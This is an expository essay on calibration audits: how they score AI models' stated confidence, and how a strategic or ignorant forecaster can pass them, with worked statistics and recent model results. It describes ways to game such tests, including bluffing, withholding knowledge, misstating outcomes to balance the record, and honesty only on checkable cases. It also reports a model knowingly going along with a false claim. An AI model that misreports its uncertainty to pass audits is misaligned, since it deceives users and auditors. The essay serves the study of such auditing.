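# Can calibration testing certify that a strategic AI system reports its uncertainty honestly?

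## What a calibration test measures and what the auditor wants to know

A calibration test compares the probabilities that a forecaster states with how often the events happen. A weather service is calibrated if rain falls on about 70% of the days for which it announced a 70% chance of rain, on about 20% of its 20% days, and so on for every probability it uses. Researchers have run such tests on meteorologists, political pundits and prediction markets, and now run them on AI models, which can state the probability that an answer is right or that a task will succeed. The auditor, who designs the test and decides whether the forecaster passes, needs only the list of forecasts and outcomes, and doesn't have to understand the weather or see inside the model.

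Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, describe a software engineer who wants an AI coding agent to fix a fault in a login service and first asks how likely it is to succeed. A second agent, built on the same model, examines the code and estimates a 72% chance. The estimate rises to 78% during the work and 92% once the patch is finished. A reviewer told to look for bugs still estimates 85%, but the patch fails. A single failure is weak evidence against a forecast of 92%, so the researchers ran 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software repairs. GPT-5.2-Codex, reviewing finished patches, gave them an average 73% chance of success, but 35% worked. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% against an actual success rate of 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% against 27%. Later models are better calibrated but still inaccurate. Suvarna,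 Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, found that GLM-5.2, a strong open-weight model, overestimated its success by 13 and 15 percentage points on two sets of command-line tasks, while two small models were off by 22 to 41 points.

An auditor would quickly fail all of these models. A model is harder to judge once somebody has corrected its numbers. Kaddour and colleagues used Platt scaling, a standard method that fits a curve from stated probabilities to observed success rates, to correct GPT-5.2-Codex's numbers. The typical gap between the two fell from 42 percentage points to 1. The engineer now gets numbers that pass, but she wants to know whether the number for her own bug is the model's real estimate for that bug, and a pass may or may not be evidence of that.

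### Calibration error, refinement and the Brier score

The usual definition comes from Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*. Take all the days on which the forecast was close to some value, find the long-run share of those days on which it rained, and compare. The forecaster is calibrated if the share equals the forecast at every value. On a finite record the two will rarely agree exactly, so the auditor measures how far apart they are. Suppose there are $T$ forecasts, the forecaster stated the value $f$ on $N_f$ of them, and the event happened in a fraction $\bar y_f$ of those. Then

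$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_f \frac{N_f}{T}\,\lvert \bar y_f - f\rvert .$$

Expected calibration error, as it is known in machine learning, is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by how often the forecaster used each probability. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) call it the canonical measure in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*.

*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) gives a ten-day example that shows what the score measures. Each day's weather repeats the previous day's with probability 0.8, and it rains on five of the ten days. One forecaster states the true probabilities of rain, 80% after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. A second understates the difference, stating 60% and 40%, and a third exaggerates it, stating 100% and 0%. The table adds a fourth, who states the base rate of 50% every day, and gives the scores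 for all four.

| Reports | Calibration error | Brier score | Calibration part | Refinement part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True: 80% or 20% | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Blurred: 60% or 40% | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Base rate: always 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Exaggerated: 100% or 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

Three of the four are perfectly calibrated, including the one who has said nothing about any particular day. The Brier score tells them apart. It is the average squared distance between forecast and outcome, counting the outcome $y_t$ as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

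$$B = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}(f_t - y_t)^2 .$$

Lower is better. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, set out the standard way of splitting it. Put all the days with the same forecast into one bin. The average squared distance from the forecast to the outcomes in that bin equals the variance of the outcomes plus the squared distance from the forecast to the bin's average. Summed over bins, this gives

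$$B = \underbrace{\sum_f \frac{N_f}{T}(\bar y_f - f)^2}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\sum_f \frac{N_f}{T}\,\bar y_f(1-\bar y_f)}_{\text{refinement}} .$$

The first part is the calibration error with squared gaps instead of absolute ones. The second measures how mixed the outcomes are within each bin. Refinement is how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, so more refinement means a lower second part. With a base rate of 50%, the worst score a calibrated forecaster can get is 0.25. Someone who states the base rate every day gets exactly that score, because their forecasts are calibrated but have no refinement.

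The exaggerating forecaster in the last row of the table fails the calibration test but has a better Brier score than two of the forecasters who pass. Anyone who keeps records can also correct this forecaster's predictions by reading 100% as 80% and 0% as 20%. Foster and Hart point out that this kind of relabelling does not change the refinement part of the score. It therefore cannot help the forecaster who says 50% every day, because all the days are in one bin and a new label would not separate them.

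Published Brier scores should also be compared with a constant forecast. Suvarna and colleagues report a score of 0.21 for GLM-5.2's predictions of its own success on a task set where 72.8% of its attempts succeed, much better than the small models' 0.30 to 0.40. Someone who ignored the tasks and said 73% each time would have scored about 0.20, though they would have needed to know the success rate beforehand.

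The Brier score has a further property that calibration error lacks. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is $p$ and states $q$. By its own lights the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2,$$

which is lowest when $q = p$. Believing 70% and saying 90% adds 0.04 to the expected penalty. A score whose expected value is best when the forecaster states its true belief is a proper scoring rule. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, wanted exactly this. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that verification schemes tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than to work out the weather. Calibration error leaves that temptation in place. A doctor whose employer grades her on it, in an example from Hartline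 and colleagues, has a reason to state a tumour risk other than the one she believes, so that her record looks better calibrated.

Foster and Hart recommend the Brier score for identifying experts, but it is hard for an auditor to use alone because it has no fixed pass mark. If rain is a fair coin toss each day, even an honest and well-informed forecaster cannot get below 0.25 in the long run. If the weather alternates predictably, 0.25 is a terrible score. Calibration error has a fixed target of zero, which a forecaster who states the true probabilities will approach whatever the weather pattern.

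### What a pass leaves open

Passing a calibration test shows, up to sampling error, that a model's reported probabilities match the observed frequencies. It does not show that the model has information about the particular case, or that its reports match its beliefs.

The repaired GPT-5.2-Codex shows that a model can be well calibrated without knowing much about individual cases. Researchers often measure the ability to tell cases apart by the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure, where 50% is guesswork. When GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed its own patches, the figure was 58%. Correcting the probabilities with a rising curve doesn't change their order, so it doesn't improve this figure. The corrected reports are therefore almost perfectly calibrated but carry hardly more information about a given bug than the overall success rate does.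 *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found the reverse when it asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most of them ranked the tasks better than chance.

A forecaster reports honestly when it states the probability it believes, even if that probability is wrong. The overconfident models in that study may therefore have been honest. When Barkan and colleagues offered them contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure, the models accepted and declined roughly as they should have if their inflated estimates had been correct. This is weak evidence that the estimates were sincere, because each model gave its estimate and its decision on the same contract, and one may simply have followed from the other.

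In other models, the stated confidence does not match the information inside the model. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) covers a small image-reading model, Qwen2-VL-2B, under 19 conditions of picture quality. Its average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90, even for dim images, where it was right 22% of the time. A confidence measure taken from the model's internals scored 82% to 99% at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, on the same scale where 50% is guesswork. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence, then asked them whether to show the answer to a user or say "I don't know". The ratings predicted that later choice clearly better than they predicted whether the answer was right. The probabilities that the models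 assigned to the answer options, after a standard correction, predicted correctness better than the ratings did.

These results make "what the model believes" harder to identify than the definition suggests. The confidence ratings in Kumaran's experiment were fairly faithful reports if a belief is whatever guides the model's conduct, but poor ones if it is the evidence about correctness that the model carries internally. On either reading, the results can be explained without assuming that the model had a motive. A strategic model, by contrast, chooses its reports for their effects, such as passing the test or getting people to rely on it. A calibration test uses the same kind of data, forecasts and outcomes, whether or not the model is strategic.

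### Dawid's theorem and its missing converse

There is a respectable reason for linking calibration with honesty, and it is a theorem in Dawid's paper. It concerns a coherent forecaster, meaning one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, who learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast. Let the auditor pick out a set of test days by any rule that uses only what is known before each outcome. The rule may select days with a forecast near 30%, or days that follow rain. Let $p_k$ be the share of the selected days up to day $k$ on which it rained, and $\pi_k$ the average forecast for those days. Then the forecaster must assign probability one to

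$$p_k - \pi_k \to 0$$

as the number of selected days grows without limit. The proof rests on a simple observation. By the forecaster's own lights, the difference between outcome and forecast on any selected day has an expected value of zero, whatever happened earlier. Differences like that cannot keep piling up on one side, and their average shrinks to nothing.

*A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) showed that a coherent forecaster who knows all the previous outcomes always expects to be calibrated, but one who does not know them expects it only under further conditions. The theorem therefore does not cover a benchmark that gives a model a fixed batch of tasks and never reveals the results.

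An honest forecaster with inaccurate beliefs can expect to be calibrated and still fail the test. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane imagined a person who is certain of rain on every odd-numbered day and certain of none on even ones. That person is coherent and sure of being calibrated, but will soon be wrong. Passing is guaranteed only when the forecaster's probabilities are the true ones. In *Calibration and Approachability*, Pomatto interprets the theorem to mean that someone who knows the probabilities that generate the data and reports them will pass in the long run.

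The auditor cannot infer from a pass that the system honestly reported the true probabilities, because the calibration condition is an equation about averages and many different reports satisfy it. In the ten-day example, the blurred forecaster and the base-rate forecaster both satisfy it. A pass is evidence of honesty only to the extent that a dishonest forecaster would probably have failed, and a strategic forecaster who knows the test will choose a report that passes.

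The problem is a little worse than that, because an ignorant forecaster who randomises can guarantee calibration and an honest, coherent one cannot. Dawid doubted that any coherent forecaster could stay calibrated whatever happened, and Oakes (1985) proved that none can. Foster and Vohra's *Calibration* (2011) restates their 1998 theorem that a forecaster who picks its numbers partly at random can be calibrated on every possible sequence while knowing nothing about the process that generates it.

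### Four kinds of misreport

In 1950, Brier worried about working meteorologists who reported probabilities that differed from what they believed. Foster and Vohra's forecaster knows no meteorology at all, and results like theirs started the literature that *Calibration and Expert Testing* (Olszewski, 2015) calls "strategic hypothesis testing". These two concerns, together with later work, give four departures from honest reporting that a calibration test can miss.

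A forecaster may bluff, giving numbers that pass the test even though it knows nothing about the events. It may withhold knowledge, as the blurred forecaster does, by merging cases it can tell apart into vaguer forecasts that still come true at the stated rate. It may give false forecasts to even out its record. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) describes a forecaster whose early results came out uneven by chance, and which then misstates later events that it knows for certain until the totals match. Or it may give honest numbers on the cases the auditor can check and false ones on the rest.

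## Running the basic audit on a model assumed honest

An auditor needs to know what an honest record looks like before they can recognise a dishonest one, so this section assumes that the model states what it believes and has no stake in the result. The auditor must still decide, in order, which questions to ask, which expression of uncertainty to test, how to group the reports, how to compute the error, and how large an error to allow. A poor choice at any step can cause a well-calibrated model to fail or a badly calibrated one to pass.

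### Questions that will resolve

The auditor needs questions whose outcomes somebody can establish but the model does not already know. Many candidates fail these conditions. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and state a probability for each. Eight of the conjectures turned out to have solutions already, two of them found by the model while drawing up the list. Three had no clear true-or-false statement. In two more, the wording omitted a condition, and the model exploited the omission to solve an unintended problem. The researchers dropped all thirteen, which moved the calibration error from 0.49 to 0.51. Exclusions could decide the result of a closer audit, so the auditor should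 set the rules for excluding questions before seeing any outcomes.

The audit also needs a rule for scoring refusals. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some models declined to answer, often over copyright. Leaving refusals out would favor models that refuse the hard questions, so the researchers replaced each refusal with a random choice among the four options at 25% confidence. But such a choice is perfectly calibrated by construction. A model that refused everything would have almost no calibration error and an expected Brier score of 0.1875, better than five of the 15 models. An audit should therefore report the refusal rate with the score.

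For forecasts of world events, the safest method is to ask about the future and wait. That can take months or years, so researchers often run backtests, which ask about past events the model should not know about. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes several ways the answers can leak. Suppose that in 2025 someone asks a model an old question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that assumes the question already has an answer can infer that the answer is no. A model could use this kind of reasoning on at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another. The remedy is to keep only questions for which the auditor could have confirmed any of the possible answers by the test date.

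Search tools can also leak later information, even when results are restricted by date. A search for "wuhan", limited to pages from before December 2018, prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the pandemic. Developers' stated training cutoffs don't guarantee that a model has seen nothing later, and Paleka and colleagues treat the model's release date as the strict limit. A model may also find human forecasts of the same event on a prediction site and copy them, and the audit then measures the forecasters' calibration.

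Leaked answers distort the audit most at high confidence, because a model that knows the answer will report nearly 100% confidence and be right. Suppose a model is right on 82% of the fresh questions it answers with 98% confidence. If half of all the questions it answers at that confidence are leaked, and it gets those right, the auditor will measure 91% accuracy.

Even without leaks, a model can be calibrated on one set of questions and not on another. Some backtests draw their questions from news reports and so include ones nobody would have asked beforehand, such as whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Pooling different kinds of question can also hide errors, because overconfidence on one kind partly cancels underconfidence on another. In ConfidenceBench, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about spatial puzzles and slightly underconfident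 about facts that no model could know. The auditor should sample the tasks that users will bring and report the results for each type separately.

### Spoken numbers, token probabilities and abstention

A language model expresses uncertainty in at least three ways. It can state a number when asked. It also assigns a probability to each token, or word fragment, that might come next, so an auditor with access to these probabilities can read off the probability of "B" on a multiple-choice question. And it can answer or decline. Experiments published in 2026 found that these three expressions of uncertainty are often inconsistent with one another, though one might expect them to be consistent in an honest model.

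Kumaran found that a model's stated confidence predicts whether it will stand by an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. Across eight models, the gap averaged 16 points on a ranking scale where 50% is chance. For token probabilities, it was indistinguishable from zero. Such a gap could arise even if stated confidence reflected only evidence about correctness, because a model that withholds every answer rated below some cut-off makes decisions that the rating predicts very well. Kumaran therefore removed from the stated confidence whatever it shared with the token probabilities. In the four models that answered without written reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision (a median of 64%) but not correctness (49%). Part of stated confidence therefore seems to express readiness to stand by an answer, whether or not the answer is right.

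An auditor could use token probabilities instead, but many commercial models do not expose them, and they work less well in models that reason at length before answering. In those models, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities in four of seven comparisons, perhaps because the uncertainty is spread over the reasoning rather than concentrated in the final token.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, looked at the third expression, declining to answer. A right answer earned 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer cost $\lambda$ points, with $\lambda$ running up to 100. A model with confidence $c$ gains by answering if

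$$c - (1-c)\lambda \ge 0, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

At a penalty of 10, the threshold for answering is 91% confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67% under penalties of 10 or more. Its decisions matched the threshold rule only 26% of the time because, like the other models, it kept answering almost every question. Explicitly instructing it to use its confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

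The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence, and every model lost less. They take this as a sign that the stated numbers are useful. This is weak evidence on this exam, because a model that always declined to answer would have scored zero and beaten all ten models even with the rule applied.

The two experiments are compatible. Kumaran's experiment shows that models are more willing to stand by some answers than others, and that their stated confidence tracks this willingness. Wang and colleagues' experiment shows that models barely change how confident they must be to answer when the penalty for mistakes rises. If a model states 67% confidence but answers when the penalty justifies answering only at 91% or above, it either does not believe the number or does not act on it, and an auditor cannot tell which from the mismatch alone.

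*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) had proposed building such penalties into ordinary benchmarks. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined give no credit for "I don't know", so an unsure model does best by guessing. The paper suggests telling the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. The penalty is 1 point at $t = 0.5$, 3 at 0.75 (the paper mistakenly prints 2) and 9 at 0.9. This is the same rule as before with $\lambda = t/(1-t)$, except that the instructions state the threshold.

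Kalai and colleagues call a model that follows such thresholds behaviourally calibrated, and an auditor can check this without asking the model for probabilities. The auditor runs the same questions at two thresholds, such as 50% and 75%. On the questions that the model answers at 50% but declines at 75%, its answers should be right between 50% and 75% of the time. Checking only that more than 75% of the answers given at the 75% threshold are right isn't enough, because a model that answers only the easiest questions would pass.

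The auditor should test whichever expression of confidence people will rely on, which is the stated number if users see it, or abstention if they see only the answers. The auditor must also specify what event the number refers to. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) separates confidence in one particular response from the model's expected accuracy on the question over repeated attempts. A model that solves a problem on half its attempts should report 50% before starting, but it may rightly report 95% after checking a finished answer. Measuring expected accuracy takes many attempts, since even 100 at such a problem leave a margin of about 10 points either way.

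### An honest model's calibration error is not zero

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 200 at each of five stated probabilities, and every one of those probabilities is true. Of the 200 answers at 80%, it should get 160 right on average, but the number will vary by chance. The standard deviation of the observed frequency is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{200}} \approx 0.028,$$

or 2.8 percentage points. In 95% of such audits the frequency will fall between about 74.5% and 85.5%. A typical set of results might look like this.

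| Stated | Right, out of 200 | Observed | Gap (points) | Sampling deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 107 | 53.5% | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 60% | 116 | 58.0% | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 70% | 145 | 72.5% | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 80% | 155 | 77.5% | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 90% | 183 | 91.5% | 1.5 | 2.1 |

The calibration error is 2.4 points, which is also what this model would average over many audits. The error is above zero even though the model is honest. The formula adds up absolute gaps, so chance deviations in opposite directions don't cancel.

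With 100 answers instead of 1,000, the same honest model would show an average error of nearly 8 points. The error would be about as large if the model spread its 1,000 answers over fifty different probabilities, because each group would again hold only 20. Auditors therefore usually put neighbouring probabilities into one bin. Wide bins reduce the noise but can hide real errors. If answers at 71% come true 80% of the time and an equal number at 79% come true 70% of the time, a bin from 70% to 80% shows a perfect match.

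The upward bias appears in real data. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) drew random subsets from 771 test sentences and measured the calibration error of a small DeepSeek model on each. The average was 0.263 with 50 sentences and 0.240 with 500. The difference is modest because the model is badly calibrated. When a group's true gap is 24 points, chance shrinks the measured gap about as often as it widens it. The bias matters most for models that are close to calibrated, where a pass or fail is hardest to call. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026), with 40 to 50 usable answers per condition, could not distinguish a condition with an error of 0.050 from another at 0.044. The first condition's error had a standard deviation of 0.049 between runs.

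*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proposed subtracting an estimate of the part that chance produces. For squared gaps, in the notation used earlier, the corrected error is

$$\sum_f \frac{N_f}{T}\left[(\bar y_f - f)^2 - \frac{\bar y_f(1-\bar y_f)}{N_f - 1}\right].$$

The correction changes the squared error for the results in the table from 0.0006 to −0.0003. Small negative values are normal in finite samples and are not evidence of miscalibration. Absolute gaps have no such exact formula, and the usual correction estimates the bias by simulation. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) gives a margin of error for the squared error.

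### The pass mark and the number of questions

A pass mark of 2 points would fail the honest model in the example about two times in three. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that tests based on the uncorrected error, like this one, reject well-calibrated models too often.

The auditor can find a better pass mark by simulation. The auditor generates imaginary outcomes using the probabilities the model reported, computes the calibration error, and repeats this thousands of times. The pass mark is the error exceeded in 5% of the runs, which is just under 4 points in the example. A forecaster who honestly reports the true probabilities then fails one time in twenty, which is called a false rejection. If the auditor instead tests each of the five groups separately at the 5% level, the honest model will fail 23% of the time.

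The test must also be able to catch a bad model. Suppose the answers at a stated 80% are really right 75% of the time. To detect this with 80% probability, while keeping false rejection at 5%, the auditor needs

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.8\times 0.2} + 0.84\sqrt{0.75\times 0.25}}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 530$$

answers. The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false rejection and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The requirement grows roughly with the inverse square of the fault.

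| True frequency when the model says 80% | Answers needed at 80% |
|---|---|
| 60% | 36 |
| 70% | 140 |
| 75% | 530 |
| 78% | 3,200 |

With the 200 answers in the worked example, the auditor would detect the 5-point fault only about 40% of the time. The table gives the number of answers needed in one group, so the whole test needs more questions. If the model reports 80% confidence on a fifth of the questions, the auditor needs about 2,650 questions to get 530 answers in that group. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same advice for checking how many relevant texts a classifier finds. If a quarter of the texts are relevant, a sample of 396 contains only 99 that can be used for this check.

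All these figures assume independent outcomes. Khaitan and colleagues' model solved two linked conjectures with one argument and three more with another, so those five successes were not independent. If questions come in families of ten and outcomes within a family have a correlation of 0.1, the sampling variance rises by a factor of $1 + 9 \times 0.1 = 1.9$, and the audit needs about 1,000 answers instead of 530.

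A model may pass a small audit only because the test was too weak to find any faults, so the auditor should publish the smallest fault that the test would probably have caught. Even a large audit has limits as a safety check. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) cautions that neither a low calibration error nor surviving an audit shows that a model is safe for high-stakes use.

### Calibration figures for recent models

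A small sample is enough to reveal a very large fault. On the 87 conjectures that remained, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra stated an average probability of 61.7% and solved 10.3%. Its probabilities implied about 54 solutions, but it solved nine, which would have a probability of about $10^{-24}$ if those probabilities were right and the problems independent. Its Brier score was 0.351, whereas a constant forecast of 10% would have scored about 0.09. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it gave at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70, so its probabilities still helped to rank the problems. It chose the problems itself and kept only those it rated at 50% or more, so the result doesn't show whether its lower probabilities are calibrated.

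The gaps are smaller on more ordinary questions. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol put nearly all its answers above 90% confidence. On 123 such answers in the easier, clean-evidence condition, its average stated confidence was 98.5%, but it was right 82.9% of the time. If its true accuracy were 98.5%, the sampling error would be about 1 percentage point. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in that condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

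For slightly older models, calibration error depends heavily on the task. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on filling gaps in proofs. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 had calibration errors of 0.12, Claude Opus 4.5 had 0.13, and Gemini 3 had 0.27 despite being the second-best performer on the task. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten models that Wang and colleagues tested had errors between 0.47 and 0.85.

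The best (lowest) Brier score in ConfidenceBench was 0.103, shared by Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini was right 82.7% of the time. A constant forecast at that rate would have scored 0.143, so Gemini's stated confidence carried information about individual answers. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105 but was right only 70.5% of the time, a rate at which a constant forecast would have scored 0.208. By that comparison, the volunteer's confidence was considerably more informative than Gemini's.

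Developers' own reports on factual accuracy provide less evidence about calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts factual errors in conversations that users had flagged, and finds substantially fewer than for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, uses AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall without web access. Mythos 5.1's net score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, was 0.57. Neither result includes stated probabilities, so an auditor cannot compute a calibration error from them.

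The net score does test behaviour, though. It deducts one point for a mistake and nothing for an abstention, which is Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 50%. A model can still score well while guessing freely. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article, reports that Claude Fable 5 came first on the AA-Omniscience index but fifteenth on a measure of how well models decline to answer instead of answering wrongly.

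Anthropic's card also gives a reason to question the assumption of honesty. Mythos 5.1 was less honest than other recent Claude models on a test that compares a model's statements under pressure with the beliefs it expresses otherwise. When a system prompt steered it towards a conspiracy theory, such as a faked moon landing, it recognised in its written reasoning that the claim was false, but it sometimes went along with the claim because it judged the harm to be low.

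## How a forecaster who knows nothing can pass

The basic audit works if the model reports what it believes. Suppose instead that the forecaster knows nothing about the process behind the outcomes, but knows how the auditor will score it and learns each outcome before giving the next forecast. Foster and Vohra proved that such a forecaster can still pass the calibration test. It can also pass nearly every other test that uses the same kind of record.

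### Matching the average

The method is easiest to see on a weaker test than calibration. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, consider an auditor who compares only the average forecast with the overall frequency of the event. After $m$ periods the gap between them is

$$R_m = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}(f_t - y_t),$$

where $f_t$ is the forecast and $y_t$ the outcome, 1 or 0. The auditor fails anyone whose gap is still above some tolerance once the record is long enough. A forecaster who states the true probabilities will almost certainly pass. So will one who forecasts 1 whenever the running error is negative, 0 whenever it is positive, and 0.5 when it is zero. Here is the rule at work on eight arbitrary outcomes.

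| Round | Total error so far | Forecast | Outcome | New total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 4 | +0.5 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 6 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 7 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 8 | +0.5 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |

The forecasts average 44%, and the event happened 50% of the time. After the first round, the total error is half a unit in one direction or the other, whatever the outcomes are. The average gap after $m$ rounds is therefore $1/(2m)$, which is about 6 percentage points after eight rounds and half a point after a hundred.

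From the second round on, the rule repeats the previous outcome. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) derives almost the same rule by asking which forecast would cancel the error made so far. The paper stresses that the rule does not depend on tomorrow resembling today. It also points out that no method can guarantee a gap smaller than $1/(2T)$ after $T$ periods, because the last outcome arrives after the last forecast. Nobody can therefore guarantee a better result on this test than a forecaster who copies yesterday's weather.

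This forecaster would fail the full calibration test on the record above. The event happened in one of the three rounds with a forecast of 1, and in two of the four with a forecast of 0. The calibration error is very high, at 0.56. To pass, an ignorant forecaster has to balance its errors separately at every probability it uses.

### Why the forecaster has to randomise

Oakes showed that no fixed rule for computing forecasts from past outcomes can be calibrated on every sequence, and Dawid gave a second proof in 1985. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (V'yugin, 2008) gives a counterexample for any such rule, in which each outcome is 1 if the rule's forecast is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The observed frequency is then 1 for forecasts below 0.5 and 0 for all others, so the calibration error is at least 0.5.

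The example shows that no fixed rule is guaranteed to pass, because anyone who knows the rule can compute the forecast in advance and choose the outcome to contradict it. Ordinary data are not chosen this way, so a fixed rule may well pass on them.

A forecaster can escape the trap by choosing partly at random. Suppose it tosses a coin each day to decide whether to forecast a 49% or a 51% chance of rain. The weather may depend on the forecaster's rule and on everything that has happened before, but it can't depend on a toss that nobody has seen. So it rains about equally often on the 49% days and the 51% days. If it rains on about half of them, both forecasts are off by about one percentage point. If it rains much more often than that, the forecaster raises both numbers.

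The forecaster needs very little randomness to pass. Perdomo and Recht describe one who computes a number by a fixed rule and then rounds it at random to one of its two neighbours on a grid. If the grid is spaced 5 percentage points apart, 89% becomes 90% with probability 0.8 and 85% with probability 0.2, so the average stays at 89% (the paper prints the two probabilities the wrong way round). The forecaster must announce the rounded number. Mannor and Stoltz (2010), in *A Geometric Proof of Calibration*, warn that announcing the average of the random forecasts instead would make the rule deterministic again, so the counterexample would apply.

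The grid must also become finer over time for the error to vanish. V'yugin proved that when the possible forecasts stay at least $\Delta$ apart, an opponent who knows the probabilities the forecaster uses to pick its forecast, but not which forecast it draws, can keep forcing an error of at least $\Delta/4$. For a forecaster who only uses multiples of 10%, that is 2.5 percentage points, which an auditor with a realistic tolerance would hardly notice.

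### Hart's minimax proof

Foster and Vohra proved that for any tolerance, however small, there is a randomised forecasting rule whose expected calibration error ends up below it on every sequence of outcomes. This holds even if an opponent who knows the rule chooses each day's weather after studying all past forecasts and outcomes. Their technical report came out in 1991 and the published paper in 1998. *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2023) reports that several journals rejected the paper without review in the years between because the result "cannot be true".

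Hart found a short proof in 1995. It treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster and a "rainmaker" who chooses the weather, possibly at random. The forecaster wants a low calibration error and the rainmaker wants a high one.

In the easy case, the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy, so it knows the probability of rain each day and can announce it, rounded to the nearest 10%. For example, it says 70% when the true chance is between 65% and 75%. If it says 70% on enough days that chance moves the observed frequency by no more than 5 points, rain will fall on between 60% and 80% of those days, so the calibration error is at most 10 points.

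So the forecaster has a good reply to every strategy the rainmaker might use. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, the forecaster also has a single strategy that is good against all of them. This doesn't follow from logic alone. Hart's comparison is that every child has a mother, but there is no mother of all children. The theorem covers finite games of pure conflict in which both sides may randomise. In such a game, a player who can secure some result by replying to a known strategy can secure the same result without knowing the strategy. Rounding the forecasts and fixing the number of days makes the game finite, so the theorem applies.

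The proof also gives the number of days. Let the forecaster use $N$ evenly spaced values, the midpoints of $N$ equal intervals, so that rounding costs at most $1/(2N)$. What remains is chance. For each value $d$, let $n(d)$ be the number of days on which the forecaster states it, and let

$$G(d) = \sum_{t:\,c_t = d}(a_t - p_t)$$

be the accumulated difference on those days between the weather $a_t$ and its true probability $p_t$. Each term has an expected value of zero given the past and a variance of at most 1/4, and terms from different days are uncorrelated. The expected square of $G(d)$ is therefore at most a quarter of the expected number of days, and the part of the calibration error that comes from chance satisfies

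$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_d |G(d)|\right] \le \frac{1}{2T}\sum_d \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[n(d)]} \le \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{N}{T}} .$$

The last step holds because the sum of square roots is largest when the forecaster uses all $N$ values equally often. With $T = N^3$ days, the right-hand side is $1/(2N)$. Adding the rounding error gives a total of at most $1/N$.

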